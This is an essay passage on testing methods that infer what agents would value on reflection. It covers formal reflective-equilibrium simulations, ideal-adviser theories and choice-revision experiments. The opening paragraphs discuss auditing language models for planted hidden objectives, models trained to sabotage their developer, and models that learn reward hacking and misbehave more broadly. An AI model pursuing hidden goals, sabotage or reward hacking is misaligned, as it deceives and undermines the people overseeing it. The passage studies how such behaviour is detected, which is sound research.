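When an audit finds nothing, the conclusion depends heavily on how far detection rates measured on planted objectives carry over to objectives that arise in ordinary training. Suppose one new model in five has a hidden objective and audits never raise false alarms. If an audit finds 58 per cent of hidden objectives, as the best tool in *AuditBench* did with hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 20 per cent to about 10. If it finds 22 per cent, as the average tool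 did on the hardest models, the probability falls only to about 16 per cent. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the true one for objectives that arise in ordinary training, and the true rate could be lower than both.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it, and added two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the others. They conclude only that their audit would detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. That seems reasonable, though three saboteurs is a small sample. An audit that caught only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight.

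The harmless models are valuable for the same reason that psychologists simulate a learner with no difference to find. In most of these tests, every model has something planted, so an agent told to look for a hidden behaviour can correctly assume that one exists. Ordinary training may leave a model with a loose set of habits that no single sentence describes. An auditor who has practised only on planted objectives could easily report a single, clear objective for such a model, with no designer to correct the mistake.

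As Wu and Che point out, the atlas method treats whatever all the reference models have in common as normal. Companies train their chatbots in broadly similar ways, so if that training tends to produce an unintended value, every model in the comparison may have it, in which case the method won't detect it.

Some researchers prefer to let the objective arise by itself. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that test models should develop in a way the real model plausibly could, because similar training should produce roughly similar internal representations. It studies models that learn to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning and then misbehave more widely. Such a model is probably a better guide than one with a planted objective to the models auditors will meet in practice. But its designers chose only the opportunity to cheat, so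 they have to infer what else it came to value, and if an auditor disagrees with them, the auditor may be right.

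## Agents built to revise their own values

Nearly all the agents described so far keep the values their designers gave them. Alice gives in to temptation, but she values a meal at the cafe at 10 both before and after the donut. Giles and Chan's learners find out which moves bring higher payoffs, but they don't learn what to value. To test idealization, a designer needs an agent that can revise its own values.

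The designer plants a set of starting values and a rule for revising them. A reflection procedure specifies what the agent learns, in what order, and when reflection stops. The method under test uses observations of the agent, or its answers to questions, to predict the agent's endpoint, which is the set of values it will hold when reflection stops. The designer then runs the agent and compares its endpoint with the prediction.

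Philosophers have already built agents that could serve in such a test, although they wanted them for a different purpose.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Someone who thinks hard about a moral question often goes back and forth between judgments about particular cases and general principles, adjusting each until they fit together. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. According to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls named it and brought it into ethics. Critics have long complained that the method is too vague to assess. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) answers them with a version that a computer can run.

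Their agent has a set of commitments C, which are sentences it accepts, and a theory T, which is a set of principles. It rates every combination of the two by a weighted sum:

$$Z(C, T \mid C_0) = \alpha_A\, A(C,T) + \alpha_S\, S(T) + \alpha_F\, F(C \mid C_0)$$

C₀ stands for the commitments it started with, and the three weights α add up to one. A is account, which measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. S is systematicity, which is high when a few principles imply a lot. F is faithfulness, which falls as the agent abandons its initial commitments. The exact measures are

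$$A = 1 - \left(\frac{D_A}{N}\right)^2 \qquad S = 1 - \left(\frac{|T|-1}{|\overline{T}|}\right)^2 \qquad F = 1 - \left(\frac{D_F}{N}\right)^2$$

where N is the number of sentences under discussion, not counting their negations. D_A adds a full point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication on which the agent has no view. D_F adds a point for each initial commitment that the agent has dropped or reversed. |T| is the number of principles and |T̄| the number of sentences they imply, including the principles themselves.

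The agent first picks the theory that gives the highest Z with its present commitments. It then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. It repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The process always ends, because every change raises Z and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with trolley cases, a family of moral puzzles about killing one person to save several. Suppose an agent holds three judgments. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from a mob. A bystander may switch a runaway trolley to a track where it will kill one workman instead of five. A man on a bridge must not push someone in front of the trolley to stop it. The agent considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. The principle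 implies the first and third judgments and contradicts the second.

With these four sentences, the principle alone is the best theory, because its systematicity is 1 and it agrees with two of the three judgments. The agent's next step depends on the weights. The table compares the weights Beisbart and colleagues chose (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity, 0.10 for faithfulness) with a version that swaps the weights for account and faithfulness.

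| Commitments, with the principle as theory | Z, more weight on account | Z, more weight on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The three initial judgments | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| All three, plus the principle | 0.978 | 0.994 |
| The principle, with the switch judgment reversed | 0.994 | 0.978 |

An agent that puts more weight on account concludes that the bystander must not touch the switch. If faithfulness gets more weight instead, the agent still believes that he may, even though it also accepts a principle that forbids it, and further rounds change nothing. This is possible because the model bars an agent from accepting a sentence together with its negation, but allows contradictions that take a step of reasoning to find. The two agents start with the same moral views and receive the same information, but end up disagreeing about whether the bystander may use the switch to save five people.

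### Where the simulated agents end up

Beisbart and colleagues tried the model in an abstract world of seven sentences, two of which make good principles but are incompatible. In one run, the agent begins with a contradiction and resolves it by dropping the commitment that fits worst with the rest. In another, its five commitments fit the two principles equally well. The agent breaks the tie at random, so two identical copies can settle on different principles. An inference method could at best predict the probability of each endpoint for this agent.

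They then ran the model from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95 per cent of runs, the agent stopped at a combination with the highest possible Z. In three-quarters of those, its commitments also exactly matched what its theory implied, which Beisbart and colleagues call a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures fell to 88 and 65 per cent.

Predictions are hard to score in the remaining 5 or 12 per cent of runs. The agent improves its theory and its commitments one at a time, so it can get stuck where only changing both at once would help. A prediction could then be scored against either the endpoint the agent reaches or the one its own standard ranks highest. Beisbart and colleagues raise the underlying question of whether following the rules justifies the result or the rules are only a means of reaching a good combination of theory and commitments.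 They lean towards the second answer but leave room for the first.

They also leave open how to set the weights. The method might fix one set of weights, the weights might depend on the topic, or each person might choose their own. The last option would make the method fit many ways of changing one's mind, but it would then give little advice about which to follow. Reflective equilibrium has long been criticized as too conservative, and in this model, whether that is true depends on how much weight faithfulness gets.

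Later work suggests that the first results were unusually tidy. Freivogel and Cacean ran four versions of the model with many more settings in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024). The versions differ in how steeply penalties grow and in whether the agent considers every possible revision or only small ones. The results depended so much on the weights and the number of sentences that they decline to say which version is best overall. In the original version, about 9 per cent of stopping points were full equilibria, compared with about 71 per cent in the first simulation.

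Freivogel has also used the original model to study whether agents converge. He generated 13,000 random worlds, each with its own pattern of implications between seven sentences, and placed two agents with different initial commitments in each. All the agents had the same weights. He looked only at full equilibria because, he argued, an unfinished reflection can't count against the method. A little over half of the 26,000 agents could reach one.

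Of these, 77 per cent could reach only one, however the ties fell. In almost a quarter of cases, then, a single agent's endpoint depended on chance, even though its values and revision rule were known. Where both agents in a world had exactly one full equilibrium, the two equilibria matched in only 27 per cent of pairs.

Reflection did bring the agents closer together in a weaker sense. Freivogel counted two positions as compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Only 7 per cent of the pairs of starting positions he compared were compatible, while 31 per cent of the pairs of endpoints were. In a separate set of 30 worlds, he started agents from every possible set of commitments, 2,186 in each world. In a typical world, about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them. Yet every sentence was accepted in at least one of those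 equilibria and denied in another.

Freivogel thinks this counts in favour of reflective equilibrium, since it rules out most positions and reduces disagreement. That seems a fair defence against the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify any position, but it is less help to a tester who needs one correct answer. Even the 27 per cent figure is for agents that all weigh account, systematicity and faithfulness in the same way, which people presumably don't.

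The agents in these simulations have all the sentences from the beginning. People usually meet hard cases one at a time, and *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models that. In its simulation, a case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it, called the tolerance. When the rule conflicts with an agent's intuition about a new case, the agent can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision.

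Suppose the central case is YYYN and the tolerance allows one difference. The agent meets NYYY, which differs in two features, but its intuition is to accept it. Changing the central case to either NYYN or YYYY would bring NYYY within the tolerance. If the agent switches to NYYN and its twin switches to YYYY, they will disagree about the next case, YYNY. It differs from NYYN in three features and from YYYY in one, so the agent rejects it and the twin accepts it. Agents in this model never reopen a case, so the disagreement is permanent, and each agent's verdict limits how it can change its rule later.

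Baumgaertner and Lassiter made every simplification they could in favour of agreement, but ten agents that started with different rules still typically reached almost ten different equilibria. Even agents with the same starting rule, intuitions and order of cases could reach different equilibria through choices like the one above, and they diverged more when they saw the cases in different orders. The agents can't talk to each other, though, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that discussion would lead them to agree much more reliably.

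None of these studies hides the revision rule and tests whether a separate method can predict the endpoint, but a tester could run that test on the same agents without changing them.

### Two arguments in two orders

A much simpler agent is enough to show what such a test can and can't settle. It advises amateur painters, and it gives honesty (value A) a weight of 0.6 and kindness a weight of 0.4. The agent tells painters what it really thinks of their work as long as honesty has the greater weight, and otherwise it flatters them.

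Two arguments can change the agent's weight on honesty. Argument 1 is that the agent should be true to whatever it already cares about most. It moves the weight halfway to 1 if the weight is at least 0.5, and halves the weight otherwise. Argument 2 is that harsh reviews make beginners give up. It lowers the weight by 0.2, but never below zero.

| Order | Start | After one argument | After both | Advice |
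|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Honest |
| 2, then 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Flattering |

The designer can score a prediction for either order exactly. For example, a method that predicts 0.6 for the second order is off by 0.4.

Such predictions can be difficult. Suppose the method has data from only one hearing of argument 1, which raised the agent's weight on honesty from 0.6 to 0.8. It might infer that the argument adds 0.2, or that it always moves the weight halfway to 1. Both rules fit the observation as well as the planted rule does. But if the agent hears argument 2 first, they predict final weights of 0.6 and 0.7, while the true one is 0.2. Detecting the error would require data on how argument 1 affects an agent that cares less about honesty. So revision rules have an identifiability problem of their own, and planting them is a good way to study it.

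Suppose somebody asks what this agent would want on reflection, without specifying an order. Two methods both recover the planted rule and predict every run perfectly, but one gives 0.6 and the other 0.2, because each treats a different order as the proper way to reflect. The designer can read the whole program and find nothing that favours either answer. Averaging the two gives 0.4, a weight at which the agent flatters people, but neither order ends at 0.4, so it is not obviously what the agent would want either.

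Longer reflection widens the gap. If the agent keeps hearing the arguments in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, the weight alternates between 0.8 and 0.6 forever. In the order 2, 1, 2, 1, it falls to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0, where it stays. The first sequence has no natural stopping point, unlike the process in Beisbart and colleagues' model, so the designer has to choose one.

### What a designer can plant

A designer can plant what an agent would want under stated conditions, or compute it by running the agent, but can't plant which conditions are the right ones. For example, the designer knows that the answer to "what would this agent want after hearing argument 1 and then argument 2?" is 0.6. The thesis that nobody can plant the right answer to what an agent would want on reflection is therefore too strong if it covers questions like this one, but it is defensible if it covers only the choice of conditions.

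The designer can find the values that the agent ends up with under any conditions worth trying. Its idealized values are the ones it would end up with under the right conditions, but philosophers have proposed several conflicting accounts of what those conditions are. The agent's program determines which values it reaches under given conditions, but not which conditions are right.

If a designer adds a line to the program marking 1 then 2 as the right order, but nothing else in the program uses that line, deleting it does not change the agent under any order. The line records only the designer's opinion about reflection, so a method that scores well against it has matched that opinion.

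Planted values also depend on a choice, since the designer of the tea hater had to decide to treat the numbers in its program as rewards. Value inference and idealization both need assumptions that observation can't supply, so the contrast between them is less sharp than it first appears. But the program reads the −1 beside tea every time it chooses a drink, and once the designer has said what counts as a reward, there is a fact about which rewards the agent has. Even a complete description of how the painters' adviser changes its mind leaves open which changes to trust.

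### Running the agent forward

Under stated conditions, nobody needs to plant an artificial agent's endpoint, because one can run the agent and observe it. This also makes artificial agents far better subjects than people. A designer can save a copy of the painters' adviser, present the arguments in one order, then restore the copy and present them in the other. Nobody can restore the smoker to the state he was in before he read the medical evidence.

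With enough copies, a designer can also find out whether the choice of conditions matters. If argument 1 simply added 0.1, both orders would lead to 0.5, and a method that predicted anything else would be wrong. The designer could then test idealization on that agent without deciding which order of these two arguments is the right one.

Many disputes about how to reflect may make no difference to the result, and simulations can show which ones. In Freivogel's worlds, for example, most agents that could reach a full equilibrium could reach only one, so their endpoints did not depend on how they broke ties. A tester could use simulations in the same way to check whether the endpoints would also stay the same under other weights.

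However, someone has to decide which conditions to vary. Suppose the adviser also hears a true and harrowing story about a painter who never worked again after a bad review, and the shock reduces the weight of honesty to zero. The weight then stays there, because argument 1 only halves it and argument 2 can't reduce it further. All six orders of the two arguments and the story therefore end at zero.

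The perfect agreement doesn't show that the agent really wants to flatter everyone. One person may think the story taught the agent how much criticism can hurt, while another may think it only upset the agent, and that a good reflection would leave the story out or let the agent recover first. More runs can't settle this, because the two people already agree about what happens in every run.

Running the agent forward shows which values it would reach under given conditions. Sometimes two sets of conditions lead to the same values, so the choice between them doesn't matter. When the values differ, the runs show how they differ but can't settle which conditions to use.

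### Planting preferences about reflection

Perhaps the agent should choose the conditions. People have views about how they want to make up their minds. They may want to sleep on a decision, hear the other side or stay away from salesmen. A designer can plant such views too. The line of code about the right order then affects the agent's behavior, because the agent uses it to decide what to listen to.

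Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, has set out a research agenda that shows how this might work. It starts from partial preferences, his term for comparisons a person makes in her own mental model of a situation, such as wishing she were rich rather than poor, all else being equal. A machine would collect these, estimate how strongly she holds each one and combine them into a single utility function. It would learn about many of them by asking short hypothetical questions, because long ones might create the preferences they were meant to reveal.

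Some of a person's preferences are about her other preferences. If she wishes she were more generous, the machine gives her generous impulses more weight. Others are about how her preferences should be combined. A philosopher may want simple principles to count for more than many separate intuitions, and the machine would then combine his preferences that way.

Suppose the designer makes the painters' adviser prefer to hear the argument that appeals to its ideals before the other one. That preference selects the order 1, 2 and the endpoint 0.6. A method that returns 0.2 has overlooked this preference, which the designer knows the agent has.

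Planted preferences of this kind can even settle cases where the original value is ambiguous. In one example from discussions of Yudkowsky's proposal, someone values the feeling of heat in his mouth without knowing that hot soup and chilli produce it in different ways. When he finds out, he could value high temperature, spiciness, both or neither. If he wants such questions decided by what he would have valued had he always known the difference, an inference method can try to work that out.

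The objection is therefore mostly right, but not completely, because an agent's preferences about how to reflect can change as it reflects. Suppose the adviser prefers to hear first the argument for whichever value currently weighs more. If it hears argument 1 first, it ends at 0.6, where honesty weighs more, so it prefers argument 1 first. If it hears argument 2 first, it ends at 0.2, where kindness weighs more, so it prefers argument 2 first. In both cases, the agent approves of the order it heard and disapproves of the other.

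One could defer to the agent as it was at the start. Armstrong does something similar, aiming to combine the preferences a person has at or around one moment. He is wary of long reflection because it can make a person's values drift at random. But deferring to the starting agent is itself a view about which conditions are right. It also has an obvious drawback. An agent that starts out wanting to hear only arguments for honesty will never hear the case for kindness, and many people would think its reflection was flawed from the outset.

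Armstrong does not always defer to the person either. Someone might want to believe any long theory that sounds convincing, and Armstrong worries that this wish would defeat the point of asking only short questions. He suggests that the wish might cancel itself out, because so many different theories can sound convincing. He also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, however certain the person is about them. These precautions are sensible, but Armstrong chose them himself instead of deriving them from the person's preferences.

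He says openly that the method constructs the utility function, with a few arbitrary choices, rather than discovering it. He also says that it is not meant to be a reflective equilibrium or any other ideal. The method should correct for a person's factual mistakes, but if the person is evil, the result will be evil too. Preferences that refer to themselves remain an unsolved problem. A common example is the urge to reject any account of our values that a machine produces.

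Armstrong's agenda is therefore mostly a more ambitious kind of value inference, which includes what people now think about their own values. Planted agents could test it well, because a designer could plant 20 preferences and five more about how to combine them, then check whether the method finds all 25. If the agent's preferences about reflection were also complete, and the agent kept them whatever it heard, the designer would know what the agent wants on reflection by the agent's own standard. That is as close as anyone can come to planting an idealization. Saying that the agent's own standard is the right one still takes a further judgment, which is hard to accept when the agent is a person who has been taught never to listen to outsiders.

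### When failing a planted case counts

The remaining, more modest objection is that failing a planted case could prove an idealization method wrong, even if no planted case can prove it right. Psychologists use parameter recovery in much this way.

For some agents, idealization should give the same result on any reasonable view of reflection. If no argument or experience ever changes an agent's values, an idealization method should return the values it started with. If the agent resembles Fred and only needs to know which box holds the diamond, the method should not conclude that the agent would stop wanting diamonds. If the agent has preferences about how it reflects, approves of every route, and reaches the same endpoint by all of them, the method should find that endpoint. A tester could build hundreds of these agents, and a method that failed on many of them would be useless for people,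 so it seems sensible to run such tests before arguing about c*.

A method can also fail at the prediction it is meant to make. If it is meant to predict what the adviser would want after argument 2 and then argument 1, and it gives 0.6, running the adviser once with the arguments in that order is enough to refute it, even if that order is a terrible way to reflect.

Other failures are harder to interpret, and the model of reflective equilibrium is a real example. In *Consistency*, a chapter of Freivogel and Cacean's report, about 73 per cent of the original version's stopping points have consistent commitments. The rest still contain a contradiction, like the agent that believed the bystander was allowed to use the switch while holding a principle against it. People usually expect careful reflection to produce consistency, so this seems to count against the model.

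But the figure covers a wide range of weights, and a defender could recommend only those that remove contradictions more reliably. A defender could also argue that an agent is sometimes right to keep both a principle and a strong judgment about a case, even if it can't yet reconcile them. Counting the 27 per cent as failures assumes that good reflection ends in consistency. Most philosophers would probably grant that assumption, but the simulation doesn't establish it.

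Because of the same difficulty, a method's failure on a test can count in its favour. Suppose a designer builds an agent that adopts whatever opinion it heard last, then runs it on a list of arguments that happens to end with one for cruelty, so the agent ends up valuing cruelty. A method for inferring what the agent would want on reflection infers that it would want to be kind, as it did at the start, because being swayed by the last speaker is not reflection. Scored against the run, the method has failed, but many people would say that it gave the better answer and that the designer chose the wrong run to score it by.

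Planted cases also can't distinguish between the two methods that gave 0.6 and 0.2 for the painters' adviser. Neither method makes a false prediction, however many agents the designer builds, and their results still differ on whether the adviser should tell painters the truth.

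## What people would want on reflection: rival standards and experiments

Nobody planted the smoker's values, and nobody can rerun him from the same starting point, so claims about what he would want on reflection need to be checked against some other standard. Philosophers have suggested the advice a better-informed version of him would give, and economists have suggested the choices he would make if he were free of error. Several experimenters have tried to get closer to such standards by showing people their own choices and asking whether they would like to change them.

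### The ideal adviser

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, or that clear fluids would help. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and situation and reasons without mistakes. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, a person's good is what an informed version of him would want him to want in his actual situation.

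Railton needs two versions of a person because knowledge changes what is useful to them. Lonnie-Plus already knows what is wrong, so he doesn't need a doctor, but he would want Lonnie to see one.

David Lewis uses a similar device in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), though he applies it to value in general rather than to one person's good. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes values being free of them. Lewis counts something as a value if people would value it after imagining it as fully and vividly as possible.

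Lonnie-Plus needs only a few medical facts to give good advice about milk. Advice about how to live requires much more knowledge, and David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that any single adviser could have it. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser must know what each is like for the person living it, which descriptions may not convey. If the adviser instead lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how he experiences the later ones. Someone who grows up in a closed religious community may find peace there partly because he knows nothing else, and an adviser who has just spent forty years as a jazz musician in New York can't experience that peace.

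The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. Sobel sees no reason to expect that the adviser would have one settled view after the shock of recovering them. The adviser's judgment might also depend on the order of the lives, just as the judgment of the painters' adviser depended on the order of two arguments.

Connie Rosati adds a problem about character in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Appreciating a life from the inside requires certain traits. A timid man and a daredevil will experience the same week of mountaineering differently, and nobody can be both at once. An adviser who changes character to appreciate each life in turn may end up with little in common with the person he advises. That person can reasonably ask why the adviser's wishes should settle what is good for him.

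Defenders have several replies, one of which is to require less information. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need to know what it is like to be a monk to recommend water, and many ordinary decisions are like Lonnie's. This reply works well when the person's goal is clear and he is missing a fact. It works less well for the smoker, who is deciding how much the evening cigarette matters to him, because somebody has to say which experiences are relevant to that.

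A second reply is to consult several advisers instead of one. If every reasonably informed version of the smoker would tell him to quit, it doesn't matter that they learned things in different orders. Where they disagree, the defender can accept that there is no fact about what is best for the smoker. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, considered a parliament of informed versions of one person to make Yudkowsky's proposal less vulnerable to Sobel's objections. A parliament can use advisers who disagree, but someone has to decide which versions get seats and how many each gets.

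Rosati herself suggested a third reply in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). The proposed ideal conditions have authority over a person only if, in ordinary good conditions (awake, calm and not making obvious mistakes), she would care what she would want under them. This seems the most promising reply because it explains why the person should listen to the adviser. But it brings back the difficulty with preferences about reflection, since her upbringing may have taught her to distrust the conditions that would do her good.

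A tester can't consult Lonnie-Plus. She can give Lonnie water and see whether he recovers, but this tests a medical prediction, not whether an informed Lonnie would care most about recovering. Nobody doubts that he would, but many people would doubt the equivalent claim about the smoker.

### Preferences without the errors

Economists traditionally judged how well off people are by what they choose. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. His choices can't show which is better for him, because they depend on the layout. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose that the manager arrange the counter to make customers better off by their own judgment. To do so, the manager has to know what customers would choose if they paid full attention, knew all the facts and had complete self-control. In behavioural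 welfare economics, researchers try to recover such preferences from imperfect choices.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification" and object that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist tries to remove the shell's distortions and identify what the agent inside prefers.

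Infante and colleagues imagine a customer who reasons perfectly. He might know everything about cake and fruit, make no mistakes in logic, and still feel more like eating whichever he sees first. Better reasoning would give him no reason to stop, because he has made no error. Economists usually assume that with perfect reasoning his preferences would no longer depend on which food he sees first, but Infante and colleagues argue that this doesn't follow from anything about correct reasoning.

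Alice, the artificial agent who gave in to the donut, has an inner rational agent inside a shell of hyperbolic discounting. The inner agent consists of the undiscounted utilities that Evans and colleagues wrote into her program. A method that removes the shell can find these utilities because a designer put them there. Success with Alice therefore doesn't support the assumption that a person, such as the cafeteria customer, has something similar inside him.

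The philosopher Daniel Hausman has replied that economists need not believe in a literal inner agent. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports his view that describing someone as having stable underlying preferences can be useful even if no such preferences exist in that person's head. On this view, a purified preference is an account of what matters most to the person, "which the agent can affirm or dispute". Hausman also accepts that the idea has a serious problem if nobody can learn about these preferences from what people do.

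This answers the objection about inventing a rational agent inside everyone. But the customer may affirm one account after breakfast and another when he is hungry, so the economist would still have to choose when to ask him.

Douglas Bernheim concedes more in his reply. In the framework he developed with Antonio Rangel, the economist first discards choices the person made without properly understanding the options. Among the remaining choices, she ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the customer understood what was on the counter both times, she leaves cake and fruit unranked. If he never takes the stale sandwich when cake or fruit is available, she ranks both above it.

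This ranking doesn't require preferences to stay the same everywhere, so it largely escapes the objection, but it leaves cake and fruit unranked. The economist still has to decide what counts as understanding. A customer who knows that cake has 400 calories but has never thought about what a daily slice does to his heart understands it in one sense but not in another. That decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

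Sugden would rather stop looking for error-free preferences. He has argued for judging economic arrangements by how many opportunities they give people to get whatever they want at the time.

### Savage's axiom

One kind of choice did look to economists like a clear error. In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put a puzzle to the American statistician Leonard Savage. In its best-known version, someone holds one of 100 lottery tickets and makes two separate choices.

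| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. This breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, which tells the chooser to ignore any event in which both options pay the same. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she takes, and without that column the two choices are identical. If she maximizes expected utility, she should take the safe option in both choices whenever

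$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

where u is the utility of a prize in millions of dollars, and the risky option in both whenever the inequality is reversed.

Allais thought the mixed pattern was reasonable. The safe option in the first choice makes the chooser a millionaire for certain, and she may think this certainty is worth a lower expected payoff. In the second choice neither option offers certainty, so she has less to lose by gambling.

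Savage had made the mixed choices himself. On reflection he changed one of them to fit his principle and concluded, "I have corrected an error." *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) begins with this verdict, but it is only one man's account of his own reflection, and he had proposed the axiom.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), they gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary prizes. Participants who broke Savage's principle then read his argument for it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Everyone then chose again.

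Few people changed their choices, and the most common pattern was still to break the principle. If the violations had been slips, a clear explanation should have removed many of them. But the sample was small, and nobody stood to win anything.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a later replication with 147 people and real money. Sixty of them broke the principle before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards, although 65 people switched. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 who had broken the principle followed it, and after reading Allais's, 33 of the 87 who had followed it broke it.

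The violations also became more uniform. Before participants read the arguments, the violations were divided fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse (risky first, then safe). Afterwards, 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern. Nobody had read an argument for the reverse pattern, because the experimenters knew of none.

The participants reflected with the help of two particular arguments, and a third might have produced another result, so the experiment doesn't establish that reflection reveals a widespread respect for certainty. But in a related experiment, people changed their choices about as often when they read both arguments as when they read only the opposing one, so they weren't just following whatever text they were given.

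### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck worried that participants might revise their choices out of embarrassment when an expert explained their mistake. So they asked people to choose rules first, then showed them where their choices broke those rules. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first part, participants decided whether a rule should make certain choices for them. For example, if a participant prefers lottery A to B and B to C, and accepts the transitivity rule, the rule picks A over C for her. If she rejects it, she makes that choice herself. The experiment included six such rules, called axioms, and any decision could determine a participant's payment. It also included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would pick C over A. These served as controls, because anyone who agrees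 with whatever rule she is offered will accept them too.

Participants accepted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites about 10 per cent. They then made 33 lottery choices. Those who had accepted an axiom were no better at following it, breaking it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't.

In the last part, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and lottery choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. The table shows what they did.

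| Rule in conflict with the choices | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence axiom only | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(A few participants did both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.) Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by the participants' own standards. They do not claim this of all violations.

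The independence axiom is closely related to Savage's principle. It requires someone who prefers one lottery to another to keep that preference when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this axiom again online with 500 people. When people's choices conflicted with the axiom, they changed the choices to fit it in 31 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 24 per cent. For the opposite of the axiom, which nobody has defended as a principle of rational choice, the figures were 31 and 22 per cent.

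So online participants who had accepted the axiom were no more willing to change their choices to fit it than those who had accepted its opposite, a bad rule, were to change theirs. Some of those who accepted the axiom probably didn't understand it. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the axiom (36 per cent) as to drop it (17 per cent), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27 and 30 per cent). An economist who used above-average thinkers as her standard would therefore find less support for the axiom than one who used everybody.

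Bayle and colleagues re-analysed the laboratory data, weighting participants equally within each axiom, however many violations they had committed. They compared how often people changed their choices to fit an axiom with how often they changed them to fit its opposite. The difference was statistically clear for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second requires someone who picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice to still pick tea when the juice runs out.

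The lack of a clear difference for the other four is weak evidence that none exists. Hardly anyone accepted some of the opposite rules, so there were few conflicts to compare. For the consistency axiom, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 79 per cent of conflicts, but the experiment produced only seven conflicts with its opposite.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans on the tea-and-juice axiom. On average, people who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for its opposite. This supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's finding for that axiom, although most violations remained uncorrected.

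But 78 per cent of the participants accepted the axiom and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 per cent accepted both. They had let two rules that always conflict make the same choice for them. This hardly seems a considered view about how to choose, and it raises doubts about how much the other acceptances mean.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who keep breaking the independence axiom may reject it, or that the axiom may be too complicated for them to notice that they are breaking it. An adviser should respect their choices in the first case and explain the axiom better in the second, but the record of revisions is consistent with both explanations.

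### Reconsidering retirement investments

Benjamin and colleagues wanted a better measure of how much risk people are really willing to take with their savings. They justify their method by appealing to ideal conditions like those Railton and Lewis describe, but claim only to have moved people closer to those conditions.

The study recruited 596 students at Cornell University, of whom 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. The students imagined living in retirement on a fixed income, and chose between safe and risky investments that would determine that income. They saw the same investments several times, presented in different ways. One screen might show 50–50 chances at ages 35 and 50, while another combined them into a 25 per cent chance of each final income.

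The computer then put pairs of conflicting answers side by side and asked the student whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. She could change either answer, both or neither. To check whether the question alone made people change their minds, the experimenters also asked it about pairs that already agreed. If a student's choices formed a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, she could rank the options or decline to.

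Students who attended both sessions revised 46.0 per cent of conflicting pairs of answers to make them agree, but revised only 1.9 per cent of the pairs that already agreed. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, conflicts fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of all those possible, and circles fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

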